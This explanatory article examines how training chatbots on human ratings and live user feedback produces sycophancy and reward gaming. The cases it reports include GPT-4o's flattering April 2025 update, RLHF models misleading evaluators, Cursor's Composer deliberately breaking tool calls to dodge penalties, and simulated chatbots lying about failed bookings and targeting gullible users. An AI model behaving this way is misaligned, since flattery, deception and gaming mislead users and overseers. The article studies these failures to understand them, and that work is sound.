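If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. Fitting starts from the raters' choices and finds the scores. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the scores that make those choices most likely are about 1 apart. The reward model computes a score from an answer's text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

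In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. If raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user in 55 percent of comparisons, the corresponding score difference is 0.2. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree 88 percent of the time afterward.

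### Learning from a single thumb

Comparisons require two answers to the same prompt, but a user normally sees only one, which they can rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in chatbots such as ChatGPT. *KTO* (2024) introduced a way to train on such ratings without a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses.

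*MR-Align* (2025) explains that the method divides the probability that the chatbot now gives an answer by the probability that a frozen copy of the original would give it, then takes the logarithm. If training has raised the probability from 2 to 4 percent, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. Training pushes this number above a baseline if the answer got a thumbs-up and below it if the answer got a thumbs-down, and the push fades once the number is far from the baseline.

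In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO did as well as methods that learn from comparisons, or better. But single ratings are biased by how strict each user is, and comparisons remove that bias. A strict user and a generous one may agree that answer A is better than answer B, even though the strict one gives both a thumbs-down and the generous one gives both a thumbs-up. If strict users mostly ask about tax and generous ones about recipes, the chatbot's tax answers will look worse than they are.

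### Raters who like to be agreed with

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four writing tasks. In existing comparison data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

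Raters can reward agreement out of mistaken belief as well as vanity. Someone who wrongly believes that a medicine is safe in pregnancy will mark an answer that says so as correct. A reliable reference would help raters avoid this kind of error, but it would not help with a simple liking for praise.

More recent measurements suggest that ratings are only part of the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, taken from successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

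The further training included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before anybody compares its outputs. If the model already gives in at that stage, it must have learned some of this from the examples, and better raters alone would not remove it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has not evaluated how people perceive the answers, so what a researcher counts as flattery may seem like ordinary politeness to the reader.

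### Errors that raters miss

A chatbot can also get good ratings by making its mistakes harder to find. This is a form of *feedback gaming*, in which a trained model gets ratings it has not earned. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it arises when nobody intends it.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and did not tell evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

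For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website, and a second model on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests each.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
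|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of outputs that were correct hardly changed. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after RLHF, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

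When judging the models trained with RLHF, the evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed 27 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

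When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The programming result is less surprising than the reading result, because the models were rewarded for passing two easy tests. The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may be harder for a person in a hurry to find.

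### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters can also use chatbots to do the rating. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text. Writing a summary takes much longer than choosing between two answers, so the figure may not apply to rating. But chatbots have improved greatly since 2023, which makes it more tempting to hand work over to them.

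If raters ask a chatbot for advice, their comparisons can shift towards its choices, as the labels did in the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Suppose 90 people compare two answers, and 30 of them follow the advice of a chatbot that always picks A. If 24 of the other 60 choose A and 36 choose B, A wins by 54 votes to 36. The reward model is then trained on a 60 percent preference for A, although only 40 percent of those who judged for themselves preferred it. If the chatbot giving advice resembles the one in training, the training reinforces preferences the chatbot already had as if they were human ones.

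*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known gaps in quality between models to filter and weight comparisons from unvetted users. A user who keeps preferring the weaker model's answers is probably not reading closely. However, the filter could also discount a careful reader with unusual taste.

Some raters do their own work but have no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions, so averaging would not cancel them out. For 18.6 percent of prompts, leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

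### How pooling settles disagreements

Even careful and consistent raters disagree, and the reward model's training data usually doesn't include who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or reading of the instructions. They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer is preferred to the alternatives.

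Suppose five raters rank a brief, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Three prefer the brief answer, then the medium, then the long, while the other two prefer the medium answer, then the long, then the brief.

| Answer | Share preferring it to brief | To medium | To long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

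Most raters rank the brief answer first, so it beats each of the others in a direct comparison. But the medium answer has the highest average ranking, so the reward model gives it the highest score. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for medium, 1.24 for brief and 0 for long, which implies that 58 percent of raters prefer medium to brief, when only 40 percent do.

Without the long answer, the brief answer would have beaten the medium one by 60 to 40, so the winner can depend on which other answers the developer happened to include. The medium answer is a defensible compromise, since everybody ranked it first or second, but a developer who pools comparisons is using this voting rule without having chosen it.

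Comparisons also don't show how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but could keep a poorer student from going to college. Because a mild preference and a desperate need can produce the same choice, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

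Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where raters seem to disagree. They tried it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1 percent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. With one version of the method, scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

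### Exaggerated preferences

Raters who know how the pooling works can exploit it. If two of the three raters who like brief answers falsely say that they prefer long answers to medium ones, medium beats long only 60 percent of the time. Medium's average win rate then drops to 50 percent, and brief wins with an average of 60 percent.

Raters can also exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than their true preference warrants. A rater who picks the warmer answer 70 times out of 100 appears to prefer it by 0.85 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, while one who picks it 95 times appears to prefer it by 2.9. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that pooled RLHF responds to this reported intensity, so raters can manipulate it.

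*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods for combining diverse ratings are not *strategyproof*, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater overstates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about, which shifts the chatbot's behaviour towards that preference.

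With k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one under which no rater can gain by misreporting, can do k times worse than the best possible policy, measured by the raters' average benefit. The proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's 1970s theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter's preference or choose between two fixed options. Suppose a rule always picks the favourite answer of one particular rater out of ten, and that answer is worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the rest. If another answer is worth 1 to each of the other nine and almost 1 to the chosen rater, the rule achieves about a tenth of the possible benefit.

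These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid them under extra assumptions. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer. If five raters want warmth to count for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, and the last one claims 26 instead, the average doubles from 4 to 8 but the median stays at 4. With enough ratings from enough people, the method comes close to the best policy, and raters gain little by lying.

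To use the median, a developer must know which ratings came from whom and be able to adjust each feature independently. The median also ignores how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere. If four in five applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a chatbot that follows the median won't mention it, however much the fifth applicant needs the money.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead proposes giving truthful raters more influence or pay over time. This suits paid workers better than users with a strong opinion, who may not care about the pay. All of this work shows what raters could gain by lying but doesn't measure how many do. A worker who will never use the chatbot has little reason to slant a rating, but a user or an activist might have one.

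### Volunteer voters on LMArena

Chatbot Arena, the source of the votes in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes to give each model, rather than each answer, a score. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of their matchups.

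LMArena told visitors that their voice could "directly influence which models move forward". Voters are therefore requesting models as well as judging them, and they may later use the ones they helped to select.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models, concluded that companies had found ways to benefit from these votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. Models from OpenAI and Google had each received about 20 percent of the data. The operator had also quietly retired 205 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47.

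Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. If each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. A company also learns what voters like by testing privately. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

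In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit variants. It estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of winning from 50 to about 51.6 percent. Arena also disputed the claim that open models received only 8.8 percent of the data, and put their share at 40.9 percent. Much of this dispute is about which models count as open, since Singh and colleagues themselves attributed 8.9 percent of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent to models with downloadable weights.

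Singh and colleagues also disagreed with Arena about training on the site's data. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70 percent raised a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a related test called ArenaHard. Arena pointed out that a language model judges that test, so the result does not show that there would be a similar gain with human voters.

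Fresh votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, as Arena says. Arena also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, but that is true only if voters can recognise a better model. Wen and colleagues trained a model on Arena votes, and its answers became more convincing but hardly more accurate. New voters would probably find those answers convincing too, so collecting more votes would not correct the score.

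Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena did adopt some safeguards, publicly listing retired models and marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. It also gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, so visitors can help train the models as well as rank them.

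The volunteers' votes now support a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue from paid evaluations was $100 million. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, and that it had begun to measure factual accuracy and task performance in addition to human preference. Checking facts can catch a model that wins votes with convincing errors.

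## ChatGPT and Cursor: products trained on live user feedback

Visitors to Arena know that they are voting, but most people open ChatGPT for help with something like an email or a rash, and they can supply training data without having decided to. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that on Free, Plus and Pro accounts, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" stays on until the user turns it off. OpenAI does not train on conversations from business, university and healthcare accounts by default.

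Google trains its models on Gemini chats while a setting called "Keep activity" is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In March 2025, the equivalent setting was on by default for adults. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users of its chatbot Claude to allow or refuse training by 8 October 2025, and new users to choose when they sign up. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. In April 2026, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot began training on individual users' interactions unless they opted out, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Copilot to train on user data by default* (2026).

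When a ChatGPT user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. When a Gemini user submits feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, including uploaded files. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years. Anthropic may also train on rated chats from business accounts.

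Few users are likely to know this. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with eBay, reviewed the feedback tools of 32 AI products. The tools were often hard to find and used unclear terms, and their designers had paid little attention to how users would benefit from giving feedback.

### Whose conversations and whose clicks

These settings determine whose habits a model can learn. Unless users opted out, Microsoft trained its models on chats from its older consumer Copilot app, which it replaced in August 2026. But it excluded everyone in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam and mainland China. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* had listed colloquial phrases and local references as examples of what its models could learn from conversations. Excluding South Korea therefore gave the models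 fewer chances to learn how people in Seoul talk.

Selection also distorts ratings, because they come only from people who bother to click. Suppose 1,000 people get a candid answer and 1,000 get a flattering one. The candid answer mildly satisfies 800 people, and 0.5 percent of them click thumbs-up. The flattering answer delights 600 people, and 3 percent of them click thumbs-up. In both groups, 2 percent of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down.

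The candid answer then gets four thumbs up and four down, while the flattering one gets 18 up and eight down. The flattering answer has the higher approval rate, 69 percent to 50, although it satisfied fewer people. These click rates are invented, but the same thing happens whenever delighted people are more likely to click than quietly satisfied ones.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, went wrong. OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves.

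The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI considered the ratings only part of the cause. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. Memory also made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

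The formula for ideal training shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the candid answer to some question scores 0.3 points higher than the flattering one, the original model gives each half the time, and the penalty for drifting from that model has a strength of 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the candid answer by e³, or about 20. Now suppose the ratings signal cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.15 points, and the memory change and the fresher data each cut it by another 0.1.

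| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Candid answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 95% |
| Ratings only | 0.15 | 82% |
| Memory only | 0.20 | 88% |
| Fresher data only | 0.20 | 88% |
| All three | −0.05 | 38% |

A team that tested each change alone would find the model mostly candid. In this example, leaving out any one of the three changes would also have kept candid answers in the majority, so it would be wrong to single one out as the cause.

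### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, has experts chat with the model, and checks its safety. It then runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users, rather than cases where ChatGPT encourages an ordinary user in a bad plan.

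The A/B test also looked good, because the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so users' approval helped train the model and then helped OpenAI decide whether to release it. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and the next group of users rewards that too. The test could show that the model had become better at winning approval, but not that approval was a poor training signal. As with Arena's votes, collecting more of the same data would not have helped.

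Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, because a company that cancelled every update over a few uneasy testers would release very little. But the testers' unease was evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased, and it conflicted with the A/B test. OpenAI could have followed it up with little effort by giving the old and new models a set of bad plans and comparing how often each praised them.

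The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use, internal signals and users' feedback that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

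In that first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit a job to sell candles can rate the answer before knowing whether the candles will sell. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it may not help with people who stay happy for years with a chatbot that always takes their side in family quarrels.

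### What OpenAI changed and measured

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This was the most important change, because it addressed the decision that had let the update through. OpenAI also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases. Volunteers can describe a problem in more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating allows, but people who sign up to try a chatbot early may like it more than most users do.

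OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

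The figures from real traffic are more convincing because they come from a random sample of answers to people's own questions. But OpenAI gives only the relative drop, so sycophancy could have fallen from 10 percent of answers to 3 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. The baseline is also a later version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI withdrew.

OpenAI trained the model against a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores as the result. If similar graders produced both, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the graders recognise. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that subtler sycophancy is an improvement in the short term, but warns that it becomes more dangerous when users don't notice it. Subtle flattery would be less likely to pass a test in which people judge the answers some weeks later, once they know how the advice turned out.

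User behaviour also trained GPT-5's router, which decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer. The training signals include how often people switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Measuring correctness matters because users have no reason to switch models when they believe a quick, wrong answer.

OpenAI has since moved towards measuring the harms that flattery can do. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the models that entered ChatGPT that August, has no section on sycophancy, but it includes tests in which a simulated user talks with the model at length about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The conversation changes with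 the model's replies, so these tests can detect a model that gives way gradually.

One of these tests again conflicted with the evidence from live use. In the self-harm conversations, 9.9 percent of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in its online tests, and it launched the model while continuing to monitor it.

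This differed from April 2025 because the online tests looked for bad responses rather than pleased users. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary chats go wrong. But online tests can easily miss rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong and the new model triples that rate, a test of 100,000 conversations would include about three cases instead of one, a difference that could be chance.

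The same report describes a better use of negative feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error in an older model's answer and gave the prompts to the new models. A grading model with web access then checked the facts in the new answers. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors on these prompts than its predecessor. The users' complaints only determine where OpenAI looks for errors. A mistaken complaint does little harm because the grading model decides whether the new answer is right. Errors that no user noticed are still missing from the set of prompts.

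### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has brought live feedback much closer to training. A developer describes a change, and Cursor's own model, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains the model on what developers do next.

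Coding models usually learn in simulated software projects. A simulation can reproduce the developer's computer quite faithfully, but not the developer, who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and rejects code that works. Jackson and colleagues use real developers instead, so they don't have to model one.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from developers' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns these into reward signals and uses them to adjust the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so a developer could work with four versions of Composer in a day.

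The speed keeps the data "on-policy", meaning they come from the same version that Cursor is training. Data from last month's version would show how developers reacted to habits the model may no longer have, and training on them could overcorrect. Frequent small corrections may also prevent swings like those on Harbour Road, but the model can still settle steadily into a bad habit.

Cursor learns from only some of its users. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, it may train on code, prompts and editor actions only if the user has turned off "Privacy Mode", which is on by default for teams. The live data therefore probably contain too much work by individuals and too little from companies with large, old codebases. Jackson and colleagues hope to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would require those organisations to share their data.

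In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, developers kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often after live training, sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waited 10.3 percent less time for a response. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. If these are relative changes and developers had previously kept 800 of every 1,000 edits, they would now keep about 818. The gain is modest, but a product that can release several versions a day could accumulate many such gains.

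A kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the developer has to go on working with the code. But Cursor runs some risk of using the same evidence twice, as OpenAI did, because it trains on developers' reactions and two of its three results also measure them. CursorBench, one of the test suites that each version must pass before release, is a partial safeguard. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, and its scores don't depend on whether the latest users were pleased.

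### Two habits that Composer learned

Live training also taught Composer to avoid penalties without doing better work. The model reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer was never penalized for failing the task in that example. Composer learned to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

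Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure costs 1 point and a discarded example counts as 0. For a task with a 30 percent chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4,

so a broken call is the better choice, as it is for any task with a less than even chance of success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then costs a full point, and even a nearly hopeless attempt is worth more.

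This habit also creates selection distortion. If Composer succeeds at 90 percent of 50 easy tasks and 20 percent of 50 hard ones, its overall success rate is 55 percent. If it breaks its tool calls on all the hard tasks, its success rate in the remaining examples is 90 percent. Developers brought the hard tasks to Composer, but the model's own behaviour removed them from the data.

The second habit was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Developers often want this, for example when a request to "delete the old accounts" could apply to two different databases. But the reward function never made another question worse than an edit, so the share of responses containing edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its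 monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, since every step from collecting the data to computing the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that the cheating is less likely to go undetected. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts that score. Real developers want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat produces something like a bug report.

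They add the condition that the reward has to capture what users want, which it did not do in either of their own examples. Developers were presumably annoyed when Composer failed to open a file or asked a pointless question. But Cursor threw away the examples with broken calls, and its reward function did not penalise the questions enough, so training still rewarded behaviour that users could see was a problem. In the case of the questions, Cursor's monitoring exposed the fault.

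If the reward function is sound, the argument works well for failures that developers notice quickly. If Composer deletes a function that the rest of the program needs, the program crashes the next time somebody runs it. The developer undoes the edit or writes an angry message, and Cursor gets the feedback within an hour. The same edit might have earned full reward in a simulation with incomplete tests.

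This feedback works much less well when the developer can't see the failure. A login page may seem to work and still let an attacker read other people's passwords. If the developer keeps the code, the edit counts as a success. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted a larger share of incorrect programs after the model was trained with RLHF, even though they could run the programs. Working developers usually have more time and a stake in the code, so they would probably catch more, but they too check only some of what a model writes.

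Delay causes a similar problem. If someone finds the flaw in the login page after 90 days, Cursor could have released more than 400 newer versions of Composer by then, all trained on data that counted the edit as good. The flaw could affect the reward only after someone traced it back to that edit.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work unattended for hours, but also clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. Some failures, such as a missing feature, are more obvious in a finished result. But it also contains more code that nobody has read, so the work users approve may more often have hidden flaws.

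The argument fails completely if the cheating pleases the user. Real users with real problems tried the April 2025 version of ChatGPT in the A/B test, and their reactions counted in its favour. A coding model could win approval in the same way by praising a developer's poor design and then building it. The danger is greater in personal conversations, where a model could learn to manipulate the users who are easiest to influence.

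Users eventually helped expose ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up, and users' feedback was among the signals it examined over that weekend. But OpenAI's staff had to interpret the complaints and decide that they mattered more than the favourable averages. A reward signal that pools everyone's reactions can't do this, because it gives a few hundred people who explain exactly what is wrong less weight than thousands who click thumbs-up.

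Companies can also detect cheating in simulated training. Cursor trained the next version of Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). During training, its researchers saw the model start leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal instead of its other tools. They monitored for such habits and added rewards to correct them when necessary. They also ran separate tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. With tests like these, Cursor doesn't have to wait for developers to object to find out whether Composer asks too many questions.

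## An experiment in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot would learn from repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings if some users rewarded harmful answers. They had language models play the users, since researchers could hardly let a chatbot practise on people with addictions to find out whether it would learn to manipulate them.

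Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy talk, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger and hoped the chatbot would approve of it.
- In bookings, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see.
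- In advice on risky acts, users asked whether to try something for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo.
- In politics, users asked questions that gave away their own opinions.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never got the same one twice. Another model then rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, and repeated the cycle with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

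### A lie about a failed booking

In one booking scenario, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The chatbot tries to book them and gets a database error. Users tend to give a poor rating when told about an error and a good one when told they have their tickets, because they can't yet know that the booking failed. During training, the chatbot learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it ignored the error and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the plan, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

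The trained chatbot learned equally bad behavior in the other settings. When a simulated pharmacist wanted to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot praised the plan and gave advice on avoiding detection. When users asked about risky acts, it left out the dangers, and more users went ahead. It also agreed strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

Before this training, the model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. It could spread between settings, as when a model trained only on risky advice also lied consistently about bookings.

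### Two users in a hundred

In these first experiments, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward a harmful reply. This assumption is reasonable for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy talk, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who would reward encouragement of a harmful habit, and others who would not. The chatbot received notes on each user, and the notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on its advice.

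Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

To see why this raises ratings, suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable. They rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while the other 980 rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

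| What the chatbot does | Average rating | Harmful replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.90 | 0 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 1,000 |
| Encourages only the 20 gameable users | 8.02 | 20 |

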